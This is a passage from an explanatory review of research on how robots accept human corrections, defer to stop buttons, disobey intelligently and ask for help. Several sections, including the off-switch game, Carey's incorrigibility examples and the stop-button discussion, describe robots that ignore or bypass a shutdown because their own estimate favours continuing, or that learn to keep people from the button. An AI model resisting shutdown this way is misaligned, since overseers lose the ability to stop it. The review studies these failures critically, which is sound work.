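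Better controls can also reduce the problem. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an operator controls a robot hand with a glove. If a robot finger is bent 40 degrees and the operator's is bent 10 when the operator takes over, copying the glove directly would make the robot's finger jump. The system instead adds the operator's movement since the takeover to the robot's position at that moment. When the operator bends their finger to 15 degrees, the robot's moves to 45, assuming the two move by equal amounts.

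### Predicting the next takeover

Yin and colleagues mainly wanted to get more information from each takeover. Their system, WHIRL, learns a small model that predicts what will happen in the next step, including the probability that a person will be in control. In the cup example, the model should predict that a person will be in control after each of steps 5 to 8, but not after the other steps.

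The robot then prefers actions with a high score on

r̂ − d̂ − 0.4p̂ − u

where r̂ is the predicted reward, d̂ is the probability that the attempt will end, p̂ is the probability of human control and u measures how uncertain the model is. This score shapes the robot's policy alongside an ordinary critic, which never uses p̂. RLIF, by contrast, makes avoiding takeovers the entire objective.

The researchers tested WHIRL on five tasks with a 16-jointed robot hand. Nobody could take over during the tests:

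| Task | Trained without takeovers | Trained with takeovers, no predictive model | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 25/30 | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 24/30 | 23/30 | 29/30 |
| Pick up and place an object | 19/30 | 18/30 | 27/30 |
| Pull a drawer open | 14/20 | 15/20 | 19/20 |
| Open a drawer, put an object in and close it | 13/20 | 12/20 | 17/20 |

WHIRL did best on every task. The first two columns are almost the same, so just adding takeovers to the training data made no visible difference to the final policy. But the predictive model also helped to train WHIRL's critic, so predicting takeovers can't explain the whole gain. When the researchers removed only the term for human control, the robot needed help for longer during training. They didn't report how this affected final success.

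By the end of training on the drawer task, a human controlled 1.8% of steps with WHIRL and 11.3% without the model, a drop of 84%. This result calls for some caution because the researchers trained each method only once per task, and a single operator supervised all the training and knew which method was running, although they followed a fixed rule about when to step in.

### A goal, or a policy that avoids takeovers?

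None of these takeover methods infers an objective from what the person did. HG-DAgger and Sirius learn which action to copy in each situation. RLIF learns to avoid interruptions, and HIL-SERL, RECAP and Q-OIL rely on somebody else to define success. This is often enough for folding a shirt, because the goal is easy to recognise and the movements are the hard part. Even a perfect objective wouldn't help the robot much without a planner that can handle cloth.

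It matters more when the takeover expresses a preference. In the cup example, the reward depends only on getting the cup to the coaster. Suppose going over the laptop takes 10 steps and going around it takes 12. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first route is worth 0.39 at the start and the second 0.31, so HIL-SERL's reward favours the route the person rejected. Q-OIL's bonus pulls the robot towards the detour, but the bonus fades as takeovers become rarer. This fading is useful if the person steered clumsily, but it is a problem if they were protecting their laptop. RECAP could learn the preference if the people judging each attempt counted going over the laptop as a failure.

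A robot trained with RLIF would learn to avoid the laptop from the takeovers alone. It would also learn anything else that affects when the supervisor steps in. If the supervisor never notices small spills, the robot would not learn to avoid them. Yin and colleagues kept predicted takeovers out of their critic because, they argue, takeovers reflect the operator's habits and attention as well as the risk of failure. They warn that a more cautious or less cautious operator might require recalibration.

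Suppose the laptop was always on the left side of the table during training, but is on the right when the robot has to carry a glass to a shelf. A robot that had learned to keep its distance from laptops could plan a new route, but one that had learned only how to act on the original table might swing around the empty space on the left and then pass over the laptop. To find out which the robot had learned, researchers would have to move the laptop, change the task and count how often the robot passed over the laptop with nobody able to intervene.

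None of these studies ran a test like this. WHIRL's tests varied the positions of objects but didn't introduce new objects or layouts. π\*0.6 folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours, so a policy can work beyond the places where it practised. But the task was the same, folding laundry, and the model's extensive pretraining may explain much of that flexibility.

We can't answer the question by counting takeovers either. In *ARMADA* (2025), which describes robots that detect their own failures and call for help, the share of human control fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA started with more human control, partly because of how it rewinds after failures, so it had more room to improve. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that fewer interventions can lower costs, but that a robot may become less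 safe or fail to finish its task without help it needs. The count would also fall if the supervisor stopped paying attention, even if the robot still carried coffee over the laptop.

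## When should a robot defer to a human?

Most of the methods so far assume that a robot gives way when someone pushes it, stops it or takes over. But a robot that plans with an objective may calculate that carrying on is better. Suppose an arm is carrying coffee along a route that it rates highly, and its owner reaches for the stop button. The robot defers if it accepts the owner's decision even though its own estimate favours another action. Whether it has a reason to defer depends on how sure it is about what the person wants and how reliable the person's judgement is.

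### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a game with one robot, one person and one proposed action. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U but can't write it down for the robot. The robot's goal is to maximize the person's utility, but it has only a probability distribution over U.

The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the person, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either presses the off switch or lets the robot go ahead. The person then receives:

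| Robot's move | Person presses the off switch | Person lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −5, because the coffee might spill on a laptop. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational person will allow the plan when it is worth 1 and stop it when it is worth −5, so waiting is worth 0.9 on average.

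The same argument works for any belief. Acting always gives the person U and switching off always gives them 0, but waiting for a rational person gives whichever of the two is larger. Waiting therefore can't be worse on average, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The gain over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's belief.

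If the robot's belief about the plan's value is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth about 1.40, a gain of 0.40. Waiting is worth more because the human can veto the plan, which has a 31% chance of being harmful by the robot's estimate. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of harm is only 2% and the gain is about 0.004. Even a tiny loss from waiting would outweigh that gain.

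The argument also requires the person's decision to depend on U. If the robot models the person as pressing the switch at random, regardless of U, waiting is worth some fraction of the plan's average value. One of the other two options, acting or switching off, is then always at least as good as waiting.

### What if the person makes mistakes?

Real people sometimes stop a good plan or allow a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with the noisily rational model:

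P(allow | U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

In their paper β measures how noisy the person is, so it is the inverse of the β here, where higher means more reliable.

Suppose the robot is certain that its plan is worth 1, and the person has β = 1. They will allow the plan 73% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.73, which is 0.27 less than acting. A robot that is already certain has nothing to learn from the person's decision, and can only lose when they get it wrong. If the robot is unsure, it may still do better by waiting:

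| Standard deviation of the robot's belief (mean 1) | Gain from waiting for a rational person | Gain from waiting for a person with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.23 |
| 0 (certain) | 0 | −0.27 |

For a bell-shaped belief with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the gain into two parts:

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(correction)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the plan rises with the plan's value, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because people's corrections tend to be right. The second is what it would lose if people made corrections at random. For the person with β = 1, the two terms are 0.56 and 0.35 when the standard deviation is 2, but 0.05 and 0.28 when it is 0.5.

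A robot that follows this reasoning won't always defer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that is sometimes right. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler has little idea when to stop it.

A designer could get more deference by making the robot less sure than its evidence warrants, but the robot would then be less useful. In the researchers' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

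The noisily rational model also assumes that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, which doesn't describe someone who panics. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any kind of error and any belief. Let p be the probability that the plan is good, g its average value if it is good, and b its average value if it is bad. If the person judges good plans correctly with probability r₁ and bad plans correctly with probability r₂, waiting is worth

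p·r₁·g + (1 − p)·(1 − r₂)·b

The printed theorem has r₂ where it should have 1 − r₂, but the proof uses the correct term.

Suppose a nervous person stops 95% of bad plans but also 40% of good ones. The robot's plan has a 90% chance of being good. A good plan is worth 1 if carried out, and a stopped plan is worth 0. If carrying out a bad plan is worth −2, acting without giving the person a chance to object is worth 0.70 on average, while waiting for the person's decision is worth only 0.53. If carrying out a bad plan is worth −20, acting is worth −1.10 and waiting 0.44. So the robot should let a nervous person stop it when a mistake could do serious harm, even though most of the stops will be false alarms.

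In practice, a robot has to learn U from what people choose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, have the person send the robot a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer. The robot estimates the person's utility from these choices, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot has a reason to defer to an error-prone person only if it is uncertain about that person's utility. If sending messages carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person.

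They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept only their best estimate never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. This matters for physical corrections because the fast update that Losey and colleagues use keeps only a best estimate of the person's weights. An arm running that update still yields to a push because of its impedance controller, not because of its estimate of the person's objective.

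### Following orders or inferring preferences

The person in the off-switch game makes one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who supervises a robot over many steps. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot decides whether to follow the order or do something else. The person knows the weights θ, but the robot has to infer them from the orders. The researchers call this model a supervision POMDP, and mostly analyse a simpler version in which each step is independent of the one before.

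They measure two things. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows an order. The autonomy advantage is how much more reward the robot gets than it would have by obeying:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1. It can never do better than the person's orders, so its autonomy advantage is 0.

Suppose someone repeatedly tells a robot arm which of two routes to take, and the low route is always worth 1 more to them than the high one. With β = 1, they order the low route 73% of the time, and an obedient robot takes it just as often. After a hundred steps, a robot that infers preferences has received about 73 orders for the low route, so it concludes that the person prefers that route and takes it every time. Its obedience falls to 0.73, and its autonomy advantage rises to 0.27.

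The robot does better here because the person's mistakes average out over many orders. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model that acts on its average estimate of θ never does worse, on average, than an obedient robot at any step. Such a robot obeys every order only if the person is rational. The more erratic the person, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn what they want.

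Their proof treats the other 27 orders as mistakes. But if a laptop was under the low route on those occasions and the robot can't represent laptops, the person was right to order the high route and the robot should have obeyed.

There is some evidence that a robot can help people by acting on the command they meant to give. In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020), ten people teleoperated a robot while a system inferred their intended commands and corrected those that seemed unintended. This reduced task time, mental workload and frustration, and increased satisfaction. But these were errors in operating the controls, and errors of judgement about what the robot should do are probably harder to recognise.

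The way a robot estimates θ also affects how obedient it is at the start. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the θ that makes the orders so far most probable and ignores any prior belief about θ. It follows the first order whenever some θ within its model would make the ordered action best. Milli and colleagues show that no other robot acting on an estimate of θ is more obedient to that first order.

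A maximum-likelihood robot also behaves the same way if it has the wrong β, because changing β only scales all the estimated weights. A wrong β can change a Bayesian robot's behaviour, since β determines how much the robot relies on the orders relative to its prior. The Bayesian robot is the best one when the whole model is right, so choosing between the two involves a trade-off between performance under a correct model and tolerance of errors in the model.

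### What if the robot's model is wrong?

Milli and colleagues simulated a person with ten features and ten possible orders at each step. They set β to what would be 0.5 here, and gave the robot too few features or too many:

| Robot's features | Obedience | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Lower than with the correct model | Can be negative, so obeying would be better |
| Some extra, irrelevant ones | Higher than with the correct model | Positive, and eventually reaches the maximum |

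Missing features can make a robot disobedient. Suppose height is the robot's only feature, and it can carry a cup at 5, 10 or 15 centimetres above the table. The person orders the 10-centimetre route because it is the only one that goes around the laptop. If the robot's weight on height is negative, the lowest route scores best, and if the weight is positive, the highest does. No weight makes the middle route score better than both others, so the robot can't explain the order and won't follow it. If it also had a feature for laptops, it could explain the order and would obey.

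A robot can use this to test whether it is missing features. It obeys every order for an initial period and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order had come first. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should pass this check nearly every time. If the robot fails too often, it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate. In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than an ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

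The check serves much the same purpose as situational confidence, but the two robots respond differently when they can't explain what a person does. Bobu and colleagues' robot learns less from the push and may carry on with its plan, whereas Milli and colleagues' robot obeys the person's order. If the robot is about to carry the coffee over a laptop, obeying is clearly safer.

The simulated people followed the noisily rational model exactly, and their features were random numbers. The results therefore show whether missing features make a robot more or less likely to defer, but not how often a real robot would refuse a sensible order.

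### Why an uncertain robot might still ignore a stop

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that uncertainty about θ isn't enough to make a robot defer, because the robot could have some other error. In Carey's main example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, with both values of θ equally likely. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot values the risky action at 54 instead of −50 when θ = 1.

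With the sign error, the robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is. Orders only give it information about θ, so no order can change what it does. In 5% of cases the person loses 50 as a result, an average loss of 2.5. Since they can never gain more than 2, they are better off without the robot. Letting them order the robot to stop doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey.

Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded response to the stop instruction. The person can now order the safe action and stop the robot if it starts on the risky one. They get 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9.

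Hard-coding fails if the robot can avoid being in a position where someone can stop it. When Carey adds a route that bypasses the stop button, the faulty robot takes it. Carey also tries changing the rewards:

| What the designer does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Gives a large reward for shutting down | The robot shuts down even when it is working properly |
| Gives the same reward for shutting down as for carrying on | The robot accepts a stop if avoiding the button has a small cost, but avoids the button if doing so has a small benefit |

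Carey's objection also applies to the initial period of obedience. Suppose a robot's software treats two actions as the same one. While the robot is obeying, its predictions look perfect, because the person keeps ordering what it takes to be a single action. Once this period ends, it might perform the worse of the two every time. If the better action was shutting down, the robot would ignore stop orders permanently.

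Carey therefore recommends a small, simple stop module that engineers could verify on its own, and that would work even if the prior, the objective or the list of actions were wrong. The robot would also need no incentive to damage or avoid the module, but Carey doesn't say how to achieve this.

These games use invented numbers, so they show that such failures are possible, not that they are common. But an ordinary robot's stop button should also work when something else has gone wrong, because that is when people need it most.

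*Human Control* (2023) gives sufficient but not necessary conditions for a robot of this kind to shut down when it should. The conditions are that the robot knows what the person values and has observed, that it can control its own shutdown, and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. A household robot would rarely meet all of them.

According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues consider it a feature when a robot ignores a fallible person's shutdown command, while Carey considers it a bug. Their practical advice differs less, because Milli and colleagues also want robots to err on the side of obedience until their models improve. They still disagree about whether a robot should ever use its own estimate of what people want to decide whether to stop. Carey has the better argument, at least for machines that are fairly safe to stop. Stopping a robot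 arm unnecessarily wastes a few seconds, while a wrong estimate could leave nobody able to stop it.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may have a reason not to defer even to a rational person who shares its goal.

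Their example is a software assistant that has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether their operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows which system the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

| User's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

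If the assistant always asks first, a user with the old system should refuse, because the payoffs of 3 and −5 average −1. A user with the new system should agree, because −1 and 5 average 2. The average payoff is then 1. If the assistant instead runs code for the old system without asking, and asks only about code for the new one, the user can infer from the question that the code is for the new system, and the average payoff rises to 1.75.

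Similarly, a robot arm may detect that its grip is slipping when the person can't, while the person knows that the laptop on the table belongs to a guest. Garber and colleagues prove that a robot can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that it knows. The robot never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the user could see the full version number instead of just its first digit. The average payoff rose from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant, which had always asked before, now ran one kind of code without asking.

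The robot could address this by telling the person what it knows. If the assistant in the first example could say which system its code was for, the user could make the right choice every time. The average payoff would be 2, and the assistant could always defer. Partial communication is less reliable, and Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message turns an assistant that always asks into one that hardly ever does. They don't know how often such cases arise in practice. They also caution that the payoff may not capture everything the person cares about, so the person may not want the policy that maximises it.

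### Intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs are trained to refuse to step into the road if a car is coming that their handler can't see. Researchers call this intelligent disobedience. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, argue that assistive robots need the same ability. A powered wheelchair crossing a busy road should brake or slow down even if its user keeps accelerating, and a smart cane should suggest another route if the one its user has chosen is blocked.

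To disobey intelligently, a robot has to identify general objectives such as safety, as well as what the person wants at that moment. It then works out what the person is planning, checks whether the plan fits those objectives, and settles any conflict with the person. Mirsky and Stone restrict the term "intelligent disobedience" to disobedience that serves the person's own goals, which excludes a robot that refuses an order for reasons of its own. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) extends the idea to AI teammates in general.

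*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide-dog problem mathematically. A leader proposes actions and can tell which ones reach the goal, but can't tell which of the others are harmful. A follower can, and either carries out or blocks each proposal. With optimal play, the follower blocks only harmful proposals, and the pair reach the goal if there is a safe way to do so.

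If there isn't, they can end up in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, where the follower keeps the leader safe but they never reach the goal. The follower earns 1 point for each harmful proposal it blocks, so its reward favours staying in the trap. This seems like a flaw in the reward, since a guide robot shouldn't benefit from keeping its user near danger. The model also assumes that hazards never change and that the follower always recognises them, and neither is true of a road.

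A robot that refuses can also show the person what to do instead. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022) describes a handheld robot that helps its user lay coloured tiles in a pattern. If the user moves it to the wrong stack, the robot refuses to pick up a tile and points to the right stack.

People seem to approve of refusals when the danger is obvious. In a study by Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, 54 people read ten short scenarios in which someone asked a robot to do something risky, such as lifting a crate above its rated capacity. They rated their trust in the robot on a seven-point scale:

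| Robot's response | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Does as it is told | 2.84 |
| Refuses and expresses concern about harm | 6.11 |
| Refuses and offers a safer alternative | 6.20 |

These differences are large, but the robot was right to refuse in every scenario, so the study can't show how much trust people would lose in a robot that refused a harmless request. Missing features would cause that mistake. Participants also read about robots instead of working with one, and most were aged 18 to 24 and lived in Ukraine.

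Since robots will sometimes refuse wrongly, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a robot must give reasons for refusing and that people should often be able to overrule it. They propose different rules for different reasons:

| Why the robot refuses | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
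| It would endanger other people or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the robot | In an emergency |
| It is illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| It would be inefficient | In an emergency |

A user who overrules the robot would have to show that they have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. The researchers have proposed this but haven't tested it. It may be hard to apply to physical corrections, because someone pushing a robot's arm away from a laptop has no time to discuss liability.

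In most of these examples, the robot refuses to go ahead. The guide dog stays on the kerb, the wheelchair brakes and the handheld robot leaves the tile where it is. A robot could do all of this and still obey every emergency stop. The hard cases are when stopping is dangerous, such as when a wheelchair is halfway across a road or a running humanoid would fall over if it tried to halt. Even then, the robot doesn't need the authority to ignore the button, because designers can make the button trigger the safest available way of stopping, such as finishing the crossing first or falling in a controlled way.

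### Stopping now and learning afterwards

When someone presses the emergency stop button, a robot has to decide whether to stop and what to infer about that person's preferences. It can use different rules for the two decisions.

Suppose a robot estimates a 5% chance that its plan is harmful. As in the earlier stop-button example, finishing a harmless plan is worth 1 and finishing a harmful one is worth −2. The person has β = 1, and 20% of the time they would press stop whatever the robot was doing. After a press, the robot's estimate of the probability of harm rises to about 10%. Carrying on is still worth about 0.7 on average, compared with 0 for stopping, so a robot that relied on its own estimate would ignore the button.

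If the robot has to stop whenever someone presses the button, it loses that 0.7 on average when its model is right, but the person is protected if the 5% estimate was badly wrong. The robot can stop without believing that its plan was bad. It can treat the press as weak evidence, raise the probability of harm only to 10%, and still wait for permission before it continues.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds this separation into a version of the off-switch game. The person sends a shutdown instruction along with their preferences about outcomes. The paper requires that their preferences about outcomes and about shutdown don't depend on each other. Under this requirement, someone who stops the arm because the phone is ringing still wants the same thing done with the coffee.

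The two decisions can still interfere with each other, because a robot that learns to avoid interruptions, as in RLIF, may learn to keep people away from the button. *The Oversight Game*, a 2025 extension of the off-switch game to many steps, has a related weakness. Its agent learns from rewards when to act and when to ask, so a mistake in the rewards could teach it not to ask.

At the other extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe work by Orseau and Armstrong on reinforcement learning algorithms that can learn the same policy as if nobody had interrupted them, provided that interruptions aren't too frequent. A robot that uses one doesn't learn to avoid the button, but it also doesn't learn that its owner objects to coffee passing over the laptop, so the owner will have to stop it every time.

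A robot that treats a press of the stop button as evidence about what its owner wants can learn to go around the laptop, so that the owner no longer has a reason to press the button. It can learn this only if it has a feature for laptops. Without one, it may draw the wrong conclusion, but its owner can stop it again, as long as the button doesn't depend on what the robot has learned.

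## When should a robot ask for help?

Human-gated methods such as HG-DAgger rely on a person to notice the robot's mistakes, so somebody has to watch it all the time. In a robot-gated system, the robot estimates when it is likely to fail, then asks a question or hands over control. The person can do something else until then, but the robot has to recognise trouble by itself.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

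Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, consider a robot that has just failed at a task and has to choose a repair. The right repair costs 1 unit, choosing the wrong one costs 11 in total, and a question costs 3. The person names the right cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

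Act: p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 10p

Ask: 3 + 0.80 + 0.15(11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask for help, because the total expected penalty is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. At 80%, it should act, because the penalty is 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting. The break-even point is about 59%. It rises to 82% if the question itself carries a penalty of 1, and if that penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

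The robot therefore needs a good estimate of p. Pathak and Krishna tested six fairly small open vision-language models and found that their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. One gave a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp. None changed how often it asked for help when the penalty for asking changed. Larger models might do better.

A robot may also be able to get information more easily from its own sensors than from a person. In the same simulations, a small classifier identified the cause of a failed grasp from the robot's force data 99% of the time, but no classifier exceeded 55% using camera images.

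### Asking in unfamiliar or risky situations

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the robot hand over control if its situation is unfamiliar or if it will probably fail.

To measure how unfamiliar a situation is, the robot trains five versions of its policy on different random samples of the person's actions. The versions tend to propose similar actions in familiar situations and different ones in new situations, so the robot uses the variance of the proposed actions as its measure. If the versions would move a cup sideways by 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 centimetres, the variance is 0.004. If they would move it by −2, −2, 0, 1 and 3 centimetres, it is 3.6.

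A robot can also fail in a familiar situation that requires precision, such as when it threads a ring over a cylinder. It therefore learns Q(s, a), roughly the probability that it will reach its goal if it takes action a in situation s. The risk of taking that action is 1 − Q(s, a).

The supervisor chooses a budget, such as requests at 1% of timesteps. The robot then sets one threshold for risk and another for unfamiliarity, so that 1% of the situations it has visited lie above each. It asks for help when a new situation exceeds either threshold, so the total can be nearly twice the budget. In the main experiment, unfamiliarity triggered requests at 1.15% of timesteps and risk at 0.79%.

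This saves the designer from guessing the thresholds, but the budget reflects the attention available, which may not match how much help the robot needs. A robot that fails half the time and one that rarely fails would both ask for help in roughly their worst 1% of situations.

Returning control to the robot needs a stricter threshold than asking for help. Suppose the robot asks for help when its risk rises above 0.30 and resumes as soon as the risk falls below 0.30. If a person brings the risk down to 0.29, the robot resumes, then asks again when the risk rises to 0.31. ThriftyDAgger returns control only when the risk is below the median for past situations and the action the robot would take is close to what the person is doing. The robot can check the second condition directly while the person is in control.

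Each switch costs the person time, so the researchers define the burden on the supervisor as

B = C·(L + I)

where C is the number of times the person has to take over, L is the time lost in switching and I is the number of actions they take each time.

The method was tested on the ring task in simulation. With SafeDAgger, an earlier method, the robot asks for help when it predicts that its action would differ too much from the person's. LazyDAgger adds a stricter rule for handing control back to the robot.

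| Method | Takeovers per attempt in training | Human actions per attempt in training | Success alone afterwards | Success with help afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, unfamiliarity only | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49/100 | 18/20 |
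| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

Both triggers helped. But ThriftyDAgger kept the person busy for longer each time, so by the burden formula it was easier on them than SafeDAgger only if a switch counted as more than about eight timesteps, and easier than LazyDAgger only if it counted as more than fifty. ThriftyDAgger also learned from 6,840 human actions and HG-DAgger from 4,392, which may explain part of ThriftyDAgger's higher success rate. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because the risk-only version learned from 5,242 actions and still did worse than HG-DAgger.

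### Asking when several options remain plausible

Sometimes a robot can do the task but doesn't know what the person meant. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. The paper's system, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next steps, adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and has the model give each option a probability.

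These probabilities may be inaccurate, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns them into a set of plausible options. The researchers collect N example scenarios and label the right option in each. An example's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. The researchers sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the cut-off q̂ to the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the share of scenarios in which the robot is allowed to fail. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q̂. It acts if one option remains and asks the person to choose if several do.

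With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, q̂ is the 341st lowest score. Suppose that score is 0.80, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.20. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, it asks. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, it uses the plastic bowl without asking.

The basic guarantee is that the set will contain the right option in at least 85% of new scenarios, averaged over all the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn. Since a robot normally calibrates only once, they adjust the cut-off to give a 99% chance that, with their particular calibration set, the right option will be included in at least 85% of new scenarios. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by the step where the model gave the right option the lowest probability, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

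The guarantee holds even if the language model is bad at the task, because the robot then keeps more options and asks more often. But it has several other conditions:

- New scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration examples.
- The language model receives a correct description of the objects.
- The robot can carry out the chosen plan.
- The person answers correctly.

The 85% target is also an average, so the robot could meet it and still make the wrong choice every time in a rare, dangerous case, such as when there is a metal bowl.

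Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots against a simpler rule, which adds options from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to a target. They set that target so that both methods would produce equally good plans.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Attempts with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
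| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |

In the kitchen, KnowNo met its 85% target for plans but completed only 76% of tasks, because the robot couldn't always carry out the right plan. It also asked for help very often. The researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions should need less help.

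### Learning when to intervene and when to stop

A robot can be uncertain without needing help, for example when it is unsure which of two equally good routes to take. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports a mismatch between uncertainty estimates and the moments when human supervisors step in.

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a lack of progress instead. It estimates the value of the robot's situation and intervenes when that value stalls or falls for a while, much as people did in the *Q-OIL* study. An automatic recovery policy then takes over, so the robot needs a human less often. But the system learns its rule for intervening in advance and doesn't update it as the robot improves.

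Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, have the system keep learning this rule during training. It chooses between three controllers:

- the robot's own policy
- trajectory correction, which steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration
- CodePolicy, a program that combines movements and gripper commands using the estimated positions of objects

Each controller runs for a limited time before the system chooses again. The system learns the value of each choice from task rewards, minus penalties for using either form of assistance and for taking longer. It compares these learned values to decide when to intervene, how to correct the robot and when to return control.

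If the system always chose assistance, it could never detect that the robot had improved. So it regularly tests the robot by turning off automatic assistance for a while. The robot passes if it makes enough progress without straying too far from a demonstrated path, and several passes in a row lead to longer unassisted periods. A person can still take over at any time.

The researchers trained a real arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel:

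| Method | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL (automatic guidance from one demonstration) | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

A person or an automatic controller still controlled the robot for 56% of training steps. Without CodePolicy, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers tested its removal. On a ring-moving task, the robot's own share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

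The 0.77% includes only the time a person spent controlling the arm. Somebody still had to be ready to take over if the robot did something unsafe, and the system didn't decide when to call them. UniIntervene++ therefore automates most corrections but doesn't show that a robot can work safely without someone watching.

### One person, many robots

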